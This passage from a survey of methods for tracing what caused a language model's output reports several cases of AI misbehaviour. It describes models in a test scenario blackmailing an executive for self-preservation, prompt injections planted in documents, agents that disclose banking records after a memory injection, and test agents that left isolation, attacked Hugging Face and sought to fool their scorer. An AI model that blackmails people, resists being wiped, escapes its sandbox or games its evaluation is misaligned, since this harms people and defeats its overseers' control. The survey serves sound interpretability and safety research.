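This preference for the original is partly deliberate. Chatzi and colleagues chose Gumbel-max for a property called counterfactual stability. Roughly, another token can replace the original only if the change multiplies that token's probability by more than it multiplies the original's. Ravfogel and colleagues instead cite Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, in which random variation affects how strongly each option appeals to a person, and they describe citing it as an appeal to precedent. Neither argument is evidence about how a particular company's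 server picked a particular word.

### Beckers's objection

Beckers objects in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, a 2026 conference paper, that the Gumbel method describes neither the machine as it runs nor the model as people intend it to be understood. On the actual machine, a pseudo-random number generator computes each draw from a seed, such as the time of day. The Gumbel method replaces this process with another and assumes the model stays the same. On the intended reading, the model supplies probabilities and the draw is random, so there is no hidden noise to carry over.

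Using the actual generator wouldn't satisfy Beckers either. If the time of day sets the seed, the most likely response to a changed prompt may differ between Tuesday and Wednesday. Someone who asks about the effect of the prompt doesn't want an answer that depends on the day.

He proposes running the model again on the changed prompt and treating each output as something it might have said. In symbols, with $x$ and $y$ the actual prompt and response and $x^*$ and $y^*$ the counterfactual ones,

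$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

On his account, the original response is no evidence of how the model would respond in another context. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt changes the context for every token. The counterfactual probabilities for the library are therefore those of a fresh draw, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Anyone with access to a chatbot can estimate them without knowing how it samples.

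Beckers argues that an investigator who wants counterfactual stability can still have it by excluding the responses that stability rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the library case, stability rules out none of the three responses, so their probabilities stay at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The Gumbel method's figures of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04 must then reflect something more than stability. Beckers makes this argument with a similar example and says the extra bias has no clear motivation. He adds that any bias towards the original response is unhelpful to someone looking for small changes to a prompt that would have produced a very different response.

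These are good reasons to report fresh draws, but the simple method can count something as a cause even when it had no effect on the probabilities. Suppose a visitor asks for a random number from 1 to 1,000, with a typo in her request, and gets 417. All thousand numbers are equally likely with or without the typo. By Beckers's method, there is a 99.9% chance that she would have got a different number without the typo, so the typo almost certainly passes the but-for test. With Gumbel-max and the same noise, she would still have got 417, which seems the better answer if we want to know whether the typo mattered.

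Someone who uses fresh draws should therefore compare whole distributions and not treat one changed response as a sign of a cause. The same-draw answer is useful when the operator used a known sampler and kept the draw. If an investigator has to infer the noise under an assumed sampler, her answer depends on an assumption that further runs can't test. This matters less if the aim is to produce a text that resembles the original. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), for example, replays the noise to generate a version of a student's writing that fits a different score.

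### Why greedy decoding may not repeat itself

Greedy decoding (temperature 0), which always takes the most probable token, should avoid these difficulties, because rerunning the model on the changed prompt then gives the one counterfactual response. On real servers, however, even an unchanged prompt can give different responses.

One reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the first step rounds away the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

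Such differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared greedy responses to the same questions across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). At one point in a response, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, so every later token had a different context.

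The differences were largest in models that write long chains of thought. One of these, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, attempted a set of competition mathematics problems. With a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and its response length typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both variations disappeared on that test.

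Yuan and colleagues suggest that the order of addition varies because parallel parts of a GPU finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results, and it says that a model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which part finishes first. The lab instead attributes the variation to batch size, the number of requests processed together. GPU programs split up their sums differently for small and large batches, and batch size depends on how many people are using the server. A user's response can therefore depend on how busy the chatbot is, although no information passes between users. Yuan and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since batch size was one of the things they varied.

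The lab rewrote GPU programs to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. It then gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. Slides from UNC Charlotte report 80 different responses with the ordinary programs and 1,000 identical ones with the new programs. A user's summary on OpenAI's forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that one task took 42 seconds with the new programs instead of 26.

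So repeatable inference is possible, but it is slower, and the lab notes that results may still differ between GPU or software versions. Changing the numerical precision can also change a greedy response. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a remedy that reduces these differences but doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Storing the Gumbel noise doesn't solve this problem, because rounding can also reverse a near-tie between two totals.

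Greedy decoding can also misrepresent how much a factor mattered. Suppose "5" and "6" are the only possible responses. If deleting the visitor's remark lowered the probability of "5" from 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy response would change to "6". A drop from 0.95 to 0.55 would be a much larger effect, but the response would still be "5". An investigator who sees a greedy response change should also look at the probabilities, and rerun the original context several times to check that rounding alone doesn't produce the same change.

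## Which parts of the prompt and the supplied documents produced the response?

A chatbot's context can contain hundreds of sentences, and often only a few of them affect a given statement in the response. Some chatbots cite their sources, but a cited sentence may support the statement without having caused it. Suppose the museum's chatbot gives the closing time as 5 p.m. based on its training and then cites the leaflet. The citation is useful to a visitor, who can confirm the time in the leaflet, but the leaflet played no part in the answer.

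A sentence can also cause a statement without supporting it. If the leaflet gives 4 p.m. as the café's closing time and the chatbot mistakes this for the museum's, the sentence about the café caused the wrong answer, but a search for supporting text would find nothing. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution. The paper's method, also called ContextCite, searches for causes.

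### How ContextCite works

ContextCite deletes many random combinations of sentences and works out from the results how much each sentence mattered:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random subset of them. Each sentence has an even chance of staying.
3. Give the model the shortened context and the question, and record the probability $p$ that it would produce the original response, word for word.
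4. Convert this probability to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear formula.
5. Repeat the deletions, for example 32 times, and fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the sentences that stayed.
6. Read the formula's weights as the sentences' scores.

If $v_i$ is 1 when sentence $i$ stays and 0 when it goes, the formula for $d$ sentences is

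$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

The weight $w_i$ is the predicted fall in the log-odds of the response from deleting sentence $i$. For example, a weight of 0.7 means that deleting the sentence should roughly halve the odds of the response. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. LASSO produced an accurate formula from 32 random deletions, although ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and deleting both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of the drops from deleting each one alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a known result that if only $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter, the number of deletions needed grows roughly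 in proportion to $k\log d$, so a much longer context needs only slightly more deletions.

This saving depends on $k$ being small. To check that it usually is, the team deleted sentences one at a time and counted those whose deletion changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. They found few, both in news summaries and in answers to questions. But the count misses sentences that repeat one another, because deleting one changes nothing while the others remain, so it is little evidence that $k$ is small when several sources agree.

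ContextCite can also score the sources of a single statement within a response, using the same set of deletions. The earlier part of the response stays in place when sources are deleted, which can hide a source's influence. Suppose a model reads that a man was born in 1990 and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The source may get a high score for the first sentence and a score near zero for the second, because the model can still calculate his age from the first.

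### How well the scores predict deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures how much less likely the original response becomes when someone deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sentences:

$$\ln p(\text{response} \mid \text{full context}) - \ln p(\text{response} \mid \text{context without the top } k)$$

The linear datamodeling score tests all the sentence scores together. The investigator deletes new random sets of sentences and, for each deletion, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain. She then ranks the deletions by these sums and by the actual probability of the response, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical.

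The team tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require facts from several documents, and news articles to summarise. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives, which were deleting sentences one at a time, measuring how sensitive the response was to small changes in the input, averaging the model's attention weights, and comparing each sentence's meaning with the response's. Averaged attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Scores for single words predicted the effects of deletions less well than scores for sentences, perhaps because words depend more on one another.

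Both measures use the effects of deletions as the ground truth, and ContextCite learns from deletions. The results are therefore good evidence that it predicts those effects with little compute, but they don't show that deletion is the right test of a cause. Deletion can also leave unnatural text, such as a "he" that now refers to the wrong man.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *SelfCite* on how often the passages that cause a statement also support it. They used ContextCite, with 256 deletions, to find citations for a Llama model's statements, and GPT-4o judged whether each cited passage supported its statement. Precision was 93.5% for summaries of government reports but only 60.8% for HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents. Part of the gap may be because a sentence can be necessary for such an answer without supporting it alone.

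When the sentences that caused an answer don't support it, the answer may be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that ContextCite had picked as causes of its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model detected its own mistakes substantially better this way than when it had the whole context.

### When two documents give the same answer

In the earlier example of overdetermination, a museum's leaflet and web page both give 5 p.m. If "5 p.m." has probability 0.9 when the model has one or both documents and 0.1 when it has neither, an investigator who deletes them one at a time will give each a score of 0.

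ContextCite sometimes deletes both documents at once, so it can detect them. The log-odds are about 2.2 for a probability of 0.9 and −2.2 for 0.1. Fitting the linear formula to all four combinations without LASSO's penalty gives each document a weight of about 2.2 and makes $b$ −1.1. The penalty that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use would lower the weights only to about 2.16.

| Documents in the context | Actual probability of "5 p.m." | Probability predicted by the formula |
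|---|---|---|
| both | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| leaflet only | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| web page only | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The formula identifies both causes but wrongly predicts that deleting one of them would matter. It can only add up separate effects, so it can't represent that either document is enough on its own. The usual measures don't show this error clearly. Across these four combinations, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings is still about 0.82, although the formula is wrong about the deletion the museum is most likely to try.

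One remedy is to give the pair its own weight. The formula $-2.2 + 4.4L + 4.4P - 4.4LP$, where $L$ and $P$ stand for the leaflet and the web page, fits all four combinations exactly. Sun describes explanations that score pairs of tokens because separate scores can't capture their joint effect. But 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs, and three documents that agree would need a weight for the triple as well.

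More repetition makes the problem worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect the linear formula may fail when many sources contain the same information. Suppose ten documents give the museum's hour and any one of them is enough. A random deletion has a 1 in 1,024 chance of removing all ten, so a set of 32 deletions has about a 3% chance of including one that does. In the other 97% of sets, the response is equally likely after every deletion, and all ten documents get a score of 0.

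A low score is therefore ambiguous. In one of the team's examples, Llama-3-8B was given a Wikipedia article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and answered that he represented the Liberal Party. The highest-scoring sentence scored only 0.04, compared with top scores of 1.82 and 34.3 in their other examples for this model. The model may have learned Askin's party in training, but the article also mentions "Askin and the Liberals" when describing an election, so more than one sentence may have been enough on its own. An investigator can learn more by deleting the whole article. The answer becoming unlikely would show that the article mattered and that its sentences overlap. If the answer stays likely, the model could have produced it without the article, though it may still have used it.

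### Sharing the credit

Shapley values are another way to score sources that overlap. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Applied to a prompt, the method starts with an empty context and adds the sources one at a time. A source's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the outcome, averaged over all possible orders.

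In the museum case, whichever document arrives first raises the log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2, and the other adds nothing. Each document arrives first in half of the orders, so each gets 2.2. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ sources and $f(S)$ for the outcome when the context contains only the sources in $S$, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

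The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full context and the empty one, which is 4.4 here. For two documents, the linear formula happens to give the same scores, but for ten matching documents it does not. Each document's Shapley value is then 0.44, a tenth of the total. An unpenalised linear fit to all 1,024 combinations would give each about 0.009, and ContextCite's penalty would reduce that to 0.

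The disadvantage is that an exact calculation needs the outcome for every subset, which means 1,024 runs for ten sources and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for the 98 sentences about Antarctica. Kernel SHAP, a 2017 method by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, estimates the values by fitting a linear formula to a sample of subsets, with most of the weight on those that keep nearly everything or almost nothing. With 98 sentences, the subsets that keep exactly one sentence have about 25 times the total weight of those that keep 49. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that deleting the sentences picked by ContextCite had a larger effect than deleting those picked by Kernel SHAP, especially when few deletions were allowed. This favors ContextCite for finding influential sentences, but it doesn't test whether the credit is divided fairly.

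A document's Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of deleting it. The leaflet's value is 2.2, but deleting it changes nothing. Shapley values also don't show whether the web page was only a fallback, because they depend solely on the outcome for each combination of documents.

### The smallest change that alters the outcome

Instead of scoring sources, one can search for the smallest set whose removal changes the response. In the museum case, that set is the leaflet and the web page together, which is also the cause under Halpern's definition. This answer doesn't suggest that deleting only one of them would change the response.

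Goethals and colleagues adapted this idea to models that sample their responses. Their prompt-counterfactual explanations identify which parts of the prompt produce a trait of the output, such as toxicity or gloominess. The researchers run the prompt several times, score each output for the trait with a separate classifier, and combine the scores, for example by averaging them. Then they replace one word or sentence of the prompt with underscores and repeat these steps. If the combined score crosses a chosen threshold, that word or sentence is an explanation. They go on to test pairs and larger sets, skipping any set that contains an explanation they have already found.

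In one experiment, GPT-2 was given the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and the stories were negative on average. Without "horrible", the average became positive, though many of the stories were still negative. The word therefore explains the negative average, but any particular negative story might have been negative without it.

Some explanations have to include more than one part of the prompt. Given a longer prompt containing a mock argument about the right to own dogs, a Llama model produced continuations with a negativity score of 0.96. Masking two sentences that called interference with dog ownership immoral lowered the score to 0.00, but masking either one alone wasn't enough to reach the threshold.

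A small model called OLMo wrote a news story from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" in each of 10 runs, and a classifier labelled 8 of the stories right-leaning. Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0 of 10, and masking the word "to" reduced it almost as much, to 1 of 10. Goethals and colleagues cite an earlier study by Behnam Mohammadi, which used Shapley values to find that seemingly unimportant tokens can have a disproportionate influence.

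Chance can also produce such explanations, because the method tests many words and keeps those that cross the threshold. One prompt led OLMo to write toxic text in 6 of 100 runs, and the threshold was 5 in 100. If the true rate was 6% and masking a word had no effect, the result would still fall below the threshold about 28% of the time. The five explanations reported for that prompt had rates of 0 or 1 in 100, which is stronger evidence. An investigator should still repeat the runs for any word that barely passes.

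Goethals and colleagues checked some of their findings on new headlines. They took 100 headlines rich in the 20 words that most often explained right-leaning stories, and 49.8% of OLMo's stories for these headlines were right-leaning. When they replaced those words with synonyms, the rate fell to 31.4%. This suggests that many of the words affected OLMo's stories in general.

### Attribution without new deletions

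All these methods run the model again for each response they explain. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) avoids this by using the attention weights that the model computes anyway. A model's attention layers contain many units called heads, and each head's weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. Some heads' weights are a better indication than others of which tokens influenced the response. In one example, a model wrote that a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game was 21 yards and listed all three distances. One head had high weights on those distances in the context, while two others had high weights on seemingly unrelated words.

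Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The researchers make random deletions for a set of training examples and fit a coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head $h$, so that the combined attention weights predict the effects of the deletions. The score of source $i$ in a new response is then

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h A_{h,i}$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. They report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that make many deletions for every response, at a fraction of the cost.

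For a single response, though, an AT2 score is a prediction based on how attention related to the effects of deletions in other examples, made without deleting anything from this context. AT2 also adds up the sources' scores, so like ContextCite it can't represent a case where either of two documents would be enough to produce the response. It seems best suited to narrowing a long context down to a few candidates, which an investigator can then test by deleting them.

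AT2 needs access to the model's internals, and ContextCite needs its token probabilities, but many companies let outsiders see only the text. Goethals and colleagues' method still works with text alone because it requires only repeated runs, though each run costs money. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second, smaller model to stand in for the one being explained.

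The method starts with a collection of prompts and the target model's responses to them. From these, a stand-in for the target model learns to give a low score, called an energy, to sentences from a prompt and response that belong together, and a high one to mismatched pairs or to responses written by people or other models. Another network, the interpreter, then learns to pick the sentences of a prompt that led to a chosen sentence of the response. Its training rewards it for picking few sentences, and for picking them so that they have a low energy with the response sentence while the sentences left out have a high one. After training, the interpreter can explain a new response without querying the target model again.

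Rezaee and colleagues describe this as observational attribution rather than causal modelling. The interpreter learns which prompt sentences tend to accompany which response sentences. On its own, this is closer to a search for supporting text than a search for causes. The leaflet's closing time matches "5 p.m." whether the chatbot copied it or answered from memory, so the interpreter would probably pick the leaflet in both cases. The team can add some experimental evidence by sending shortened prompts to the target model during training and learning from the new responses, but they treat this step as optional.

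### Tests with a known cause

The best check on these methods is a case where the investigator already knows which source the model used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) creates such cases by giving models false information. One question asks where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model has learned that the answer is Newport, but one passage in its context places the club in Ankara and another in Calgary. If the model answers "Calgary", the answer almost certainly came from the passage about Calgary. Other contexts contain one false passage, one irrelevant passage with a distracting answer, or one of each. The researchers also swap the order of paired passages.

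They tested four token-scoring methods on five models and four datasets. One masks each token in turn, another uses gradients (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly), and a third uses attention weights. The fourth, their own MechLight, uses attention heads that earlier research on model internals had linked to the use of context. The researchers checked whether tokens from the passage the model had used ranked above the others, whether the scores were enough to predict which passage it had used, and whether the answer token itself ranked highest.

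MechLight did best overall, but all four methods became less accurate as the context grew longer. All four were also biased by position, with masking and gradients tending to select the passage nearer the question, and attention and MechLight the earlier one. Sun and colleagues conclude that the widely used gradient and attention methods do little to show which part of the context a model relied on.

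These results are a strong reason to distrust highlighted words in a long prompt, but they don't show how well ContextCite works. The team didn't test it, and ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences, which is quite different from masking one token at a time. The design also requires every passage to give a different answer so that the researchers can tell which one the model used. This excludes cases like the museum's, in which the sources agree.

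Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the response. They report that it gave the planted text the highest score in more than 95% of cases, though the rate varied with the attack. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised attacks on Phi-3-mini. These are fairly easy cases, because a successful injection usually changes the whole response and no other sentence gives the same instruction. ContextCite did worse when the planted text changed only a detail. In one case, a planted sentence told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player, and most of the answer still came from the rest of the article.

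The researchers planted text in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it, and the model refused. ContextCite's top-ranked sentence was instead one about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. The model still refused when the researchers removed the planted text, so this apparent error may have been a correct ranking.

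## Which reasoning steps or earlier actions produced the response?

A reasoning step can cause a response just as a sentence in a document can, since both are part of the context. Suppose the library's chatbot writes several lines of reasoning before it answers "5 p.m.", including "5 June falls in the summer period", and an investigator wants to know whether that sentence affected the answer.

She could delete it, as she would delete a sentence from the notice, but she must then decide whether to keep the reasoning that follows. If she keeps that reasoning, a later line such as "so 6 becomes 5" still leads to the same answer. If she removes it and lets the model continue, the model will often write the deleted sentence again, because the notice and the date are still in the context. Either way the answer stays the same, so the sentence seems not to matter.

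She could instead replace the sentence with one of her own, such as "5 June is not in the summer period." But the model might never write that here. It may correct the sentence, in which case she would learn little about how it uses its own reasoning. Researchers call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

### Resampling

Resampling largely avoids both problems. The investigator cuts the chain of thought just before the sentence and has the model continue from there many times. Some continuations begin with a sentence that means the same, and others begin differently. The text before the cut is identical in all of them, so only random sampling determines which kind the model produces. Comparing the two groups is therefore much like running a randomised trial.

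Here is an example with invented counts. When the investigator keeps the sentence and generates 100 continuations, 95 end in "5 p.m." and 5 in "6 p.m." She then cuts just before the sentence and generates another 100:

| What happens after the cut | Continuations | "5 p.m." | "6 p.m." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next sentence means the same | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| The next sentence differs, but the summer period comes up later | 30 | 27 | 3 |
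| The summer period never comes up | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Across all 100, the share of "5 p.m." is 85%, only 10 points lower than with the sentence. But in 60 of them the model wrote the sentence again. The share is 70% in the 40 that begin differently, and 10% in the 10 that never mention the summer period.

The last figure comes closest to showing what happens without the idea, but it is the least like a randomised trial, because the investigator picks those 10 continuations based on what happened after the cut. If the model misread the date in some of them, the misreading could have caused both the missing sentence and the wrong answer.

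Researchers often express such a change as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ with the sentence and $p'(a)$ is its probability without it, then

$$D_{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

This is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same. For the three comparisons above it is 0.07, 0.32 and 2.38.

### Plans and changes of direction

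In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find the important sentences in mathematical reasoning. They chose 10 problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the team generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they kept those whose next sentence had a different meaning, which correspond to the 70% in the library example. A separate model scored sentence similarity, and the team set the cut-off at the median in their data, so what counts as "different" is partly their choice.

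Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back to an earlier step, had larger effects on the final answer than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. Calculations matter most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. The results probably differ because a plan often makes the later calculation almost inevitable. The model needs the calculation to get the answer, but if someone cuts the text off just before the calculation and lets the model continue, it does the same calculation again.

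In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by reasoning that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. The proportion of continuations that reached the correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Sentence 13 is a good explanation of why the model answered 19 rather than 20. The older method misses it because the model had not yet done the conversion at that point.

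Bogdan and colleagues also measured links between sentences by blocking the network's attention to one sentence and recording how the probabilities of later tokens changed. In the same problem, this linked the sentence about rechecking the 20 to the later sentence about the conflict between 20 and 19. The scores agreed only loosely with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20). Some disagreement is expected, since resampling measures a sentence's total effect and blocking attention is meant to isolate its direct effect. The team acknowledges that blocking attention gives the network unusual input and that neither method fully handles overdetermination.

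### Dramatic sentences with little effect

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove an idea from the reasoning altogether. Whenever a similar sentence reappeared, they resampled from that point. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed before its idea stops reappearing. They then compared the outcomes when the idea was present with those when it was absent throughout.

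They applied this to a test scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. For each of four reasoning models, the team collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

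Some of the chains contained sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing these sentences changed the outcomes very little, although a reader would naturally take them as the reason for the blackmail. The KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points if there were only two equally likely outcomes. Self-preservation sentences were also the easiest kind to remove, usually taking one to four interventions. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This difference appeared only when the team kept the idea out of the whole chain; when they replaced just the one sentence, all the categories looked about equally important.

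Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival were rationalisations, but they call the result a null finding, not definitive evidence about self-preservation, because their method examines only the text. Another reason for caution is that when the sentence about survival is removed, the prompt still contains the news of the planned wipe and an instruction to consider what the model's situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. So the experiment is good evidence that writing the sentence made little difference, but much weaker evidence that the threat of being wiped made little difference. The planning sentences had more effect, but a plan to blackmail someone is so close to the decision to do it that it doesn't explain much.

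These figures are also averages. With 100 continuations on each side, chance alone often produces a difference of 5 points or more, so an investigator couldn't detect a shift of 2 to 4 points for one sentence in one chain without many more runs.

The same team tested how much off-policy text distorts the results. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other chains had close to no effect on how often the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, reducing blackmail by up to 100%. The immediate effects were more alike, with 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of the model's own changing the plan in the text right around them. This is consistent with the team's observation that models often ignore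 or quickly overwrite text that doesn't fit.

A sentence can also predict the response almost perfectly without having much effect on it. When a small model assessed job applicants, 99% of the chains of thought containing "Therefore, the answer is no" led to a rejection, but the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

Sometimes many steps each contribute a little to a response. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt and supplied the first sentence of the chain, then the first two, and so on, generating 100 continuations each time. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they supplied more of the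 chain, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many sentences slightly, so testing them one at a time might show that none mattered much, even though together they produced the answer.

### When the reasoning changes and the answer doesn't

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) audited an agent based on GPT-4o by reversing the logic of its first reasoning step, letting it continue from there, and having another model judge how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of cases for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the reversed step denied that humans cause climate change, but the final answer was almost the same.

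Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the written reasoning was "Reasoning Theater" and that the model answered from what it had learned in training. But the paper also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original position. If so, the agent used its written reasoning, at least to find the mistake.

Suppose the investigator changes the library chatbot's reasoning to "5 June is not in the summer period." The model continues, "Actually, the notice says summer hours start on 1 June," and still answers "5 p.m." The unchanged answer doesn't rule out that the original sentence produced the original answer, because the model could reread the notice as a backup. This would be preemption, as in the museum leaflet example.

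The investigator can learn more by reading the continuations. If they contain corrections, she can resample each time one appears, as in the blackmail experiment. If the answer then changes, the model had been relying on the correction. If it stays the same, the written reasoning more likely had no effect on the answer, though the network could also have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. The audit's percentages combine all these cases. They come from a single-author preprint that mentions 500 queries in one place and 30 reasoning traces in another, so it is unclear how many answers they summarise. The low figure for mathematics is more informative because the answer usually did change there, which suggests that the agent was using the steps.

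### Tracing an agent's earlier actions

An agent's response may be an action, such as sending an email, and the cause may be something the agent read or did many steps earlier. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for finding such causes. It contains 1,351 trajectories, which are records of an agent's instructions, messages, tool use and stored memories. The behaviour to be explained is an ordinary step in the user's task in 409 trajectories, an unsafe action in 532 and a refusal in 410.

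In each trajectory, one earlier component is labeled as the primary cause. Some unsafe actions also have an attack chain, which traces how a harmful influence spread, and an execution chain, which lists the steps that carried out the action. In one example, an agent discloses banking records. The primary cause is an instruction in its stored memory, and the execution chain consists of the tool operations between that instruction and the disclosure.

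The team tested two simple methods. Incremental attribution reveals the trajectory one component at a time and measures how much each makes the final behaviour more likely. It ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of cases. Leave-one-out attribution deletes one component at a time and managed 53.7%. Both did worse when the cause was further back. The figures for leave-one-out are:

| Behaviour | Cause immediately before it | Cause further back |
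|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | 95% | 45% |
| Ordinary task step | 100% | 12% |

The 100% means little, because those trajectories usually had only two candidates. The other drops are large for such short delays, since the labelled cause was on average only two to four components back.

Chen and colleagues explain that the steps between the original cause and the final action offer plausible competing explanations. These steps can also make a deletion test miss the original cause. Suppose the library's agent reads an email asking it to send the membership list to an outside address. It writes itself a note to do this, looks up the list and sends it. If an investigator deletes the email and measures how likely the last step is, the email appears to have had no effect because the note is still there. The benchmark's results fit this explanation. Leave-one-out's three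 highest-ranked components included between 64% and 90% of the execution chain, depending on the source of the trajectories, but only 21% to 29% of the attack chain.

A better test would cut the trajectory before the email and let the agent act again without it. The agent would then write the note only if something else led it to. This is resampling applied to actions, and it is harder because the investigator also has to restore the files, websites and people the agent was dealing with.

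The accuracy figures measure agreement with labels that may be wrong. A language model helped produce the labels, and Chen and colleagues accept that some trajectories have other plausible explanations. Allowing only one primary cause is also a strong assumption, because Strobel and colleagues found several minimal causes for most of the predictions they studied.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

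In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a set of computer security tasks called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a causal account of what the agents did. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI preparing it.

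According to METR, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to learn how the tasks were scored rather than to steal the answers. METR based this on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. Stealing the answers would therefore have helped them little. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began on 11 July, their messages were also mostly about ways to fool the scorer.

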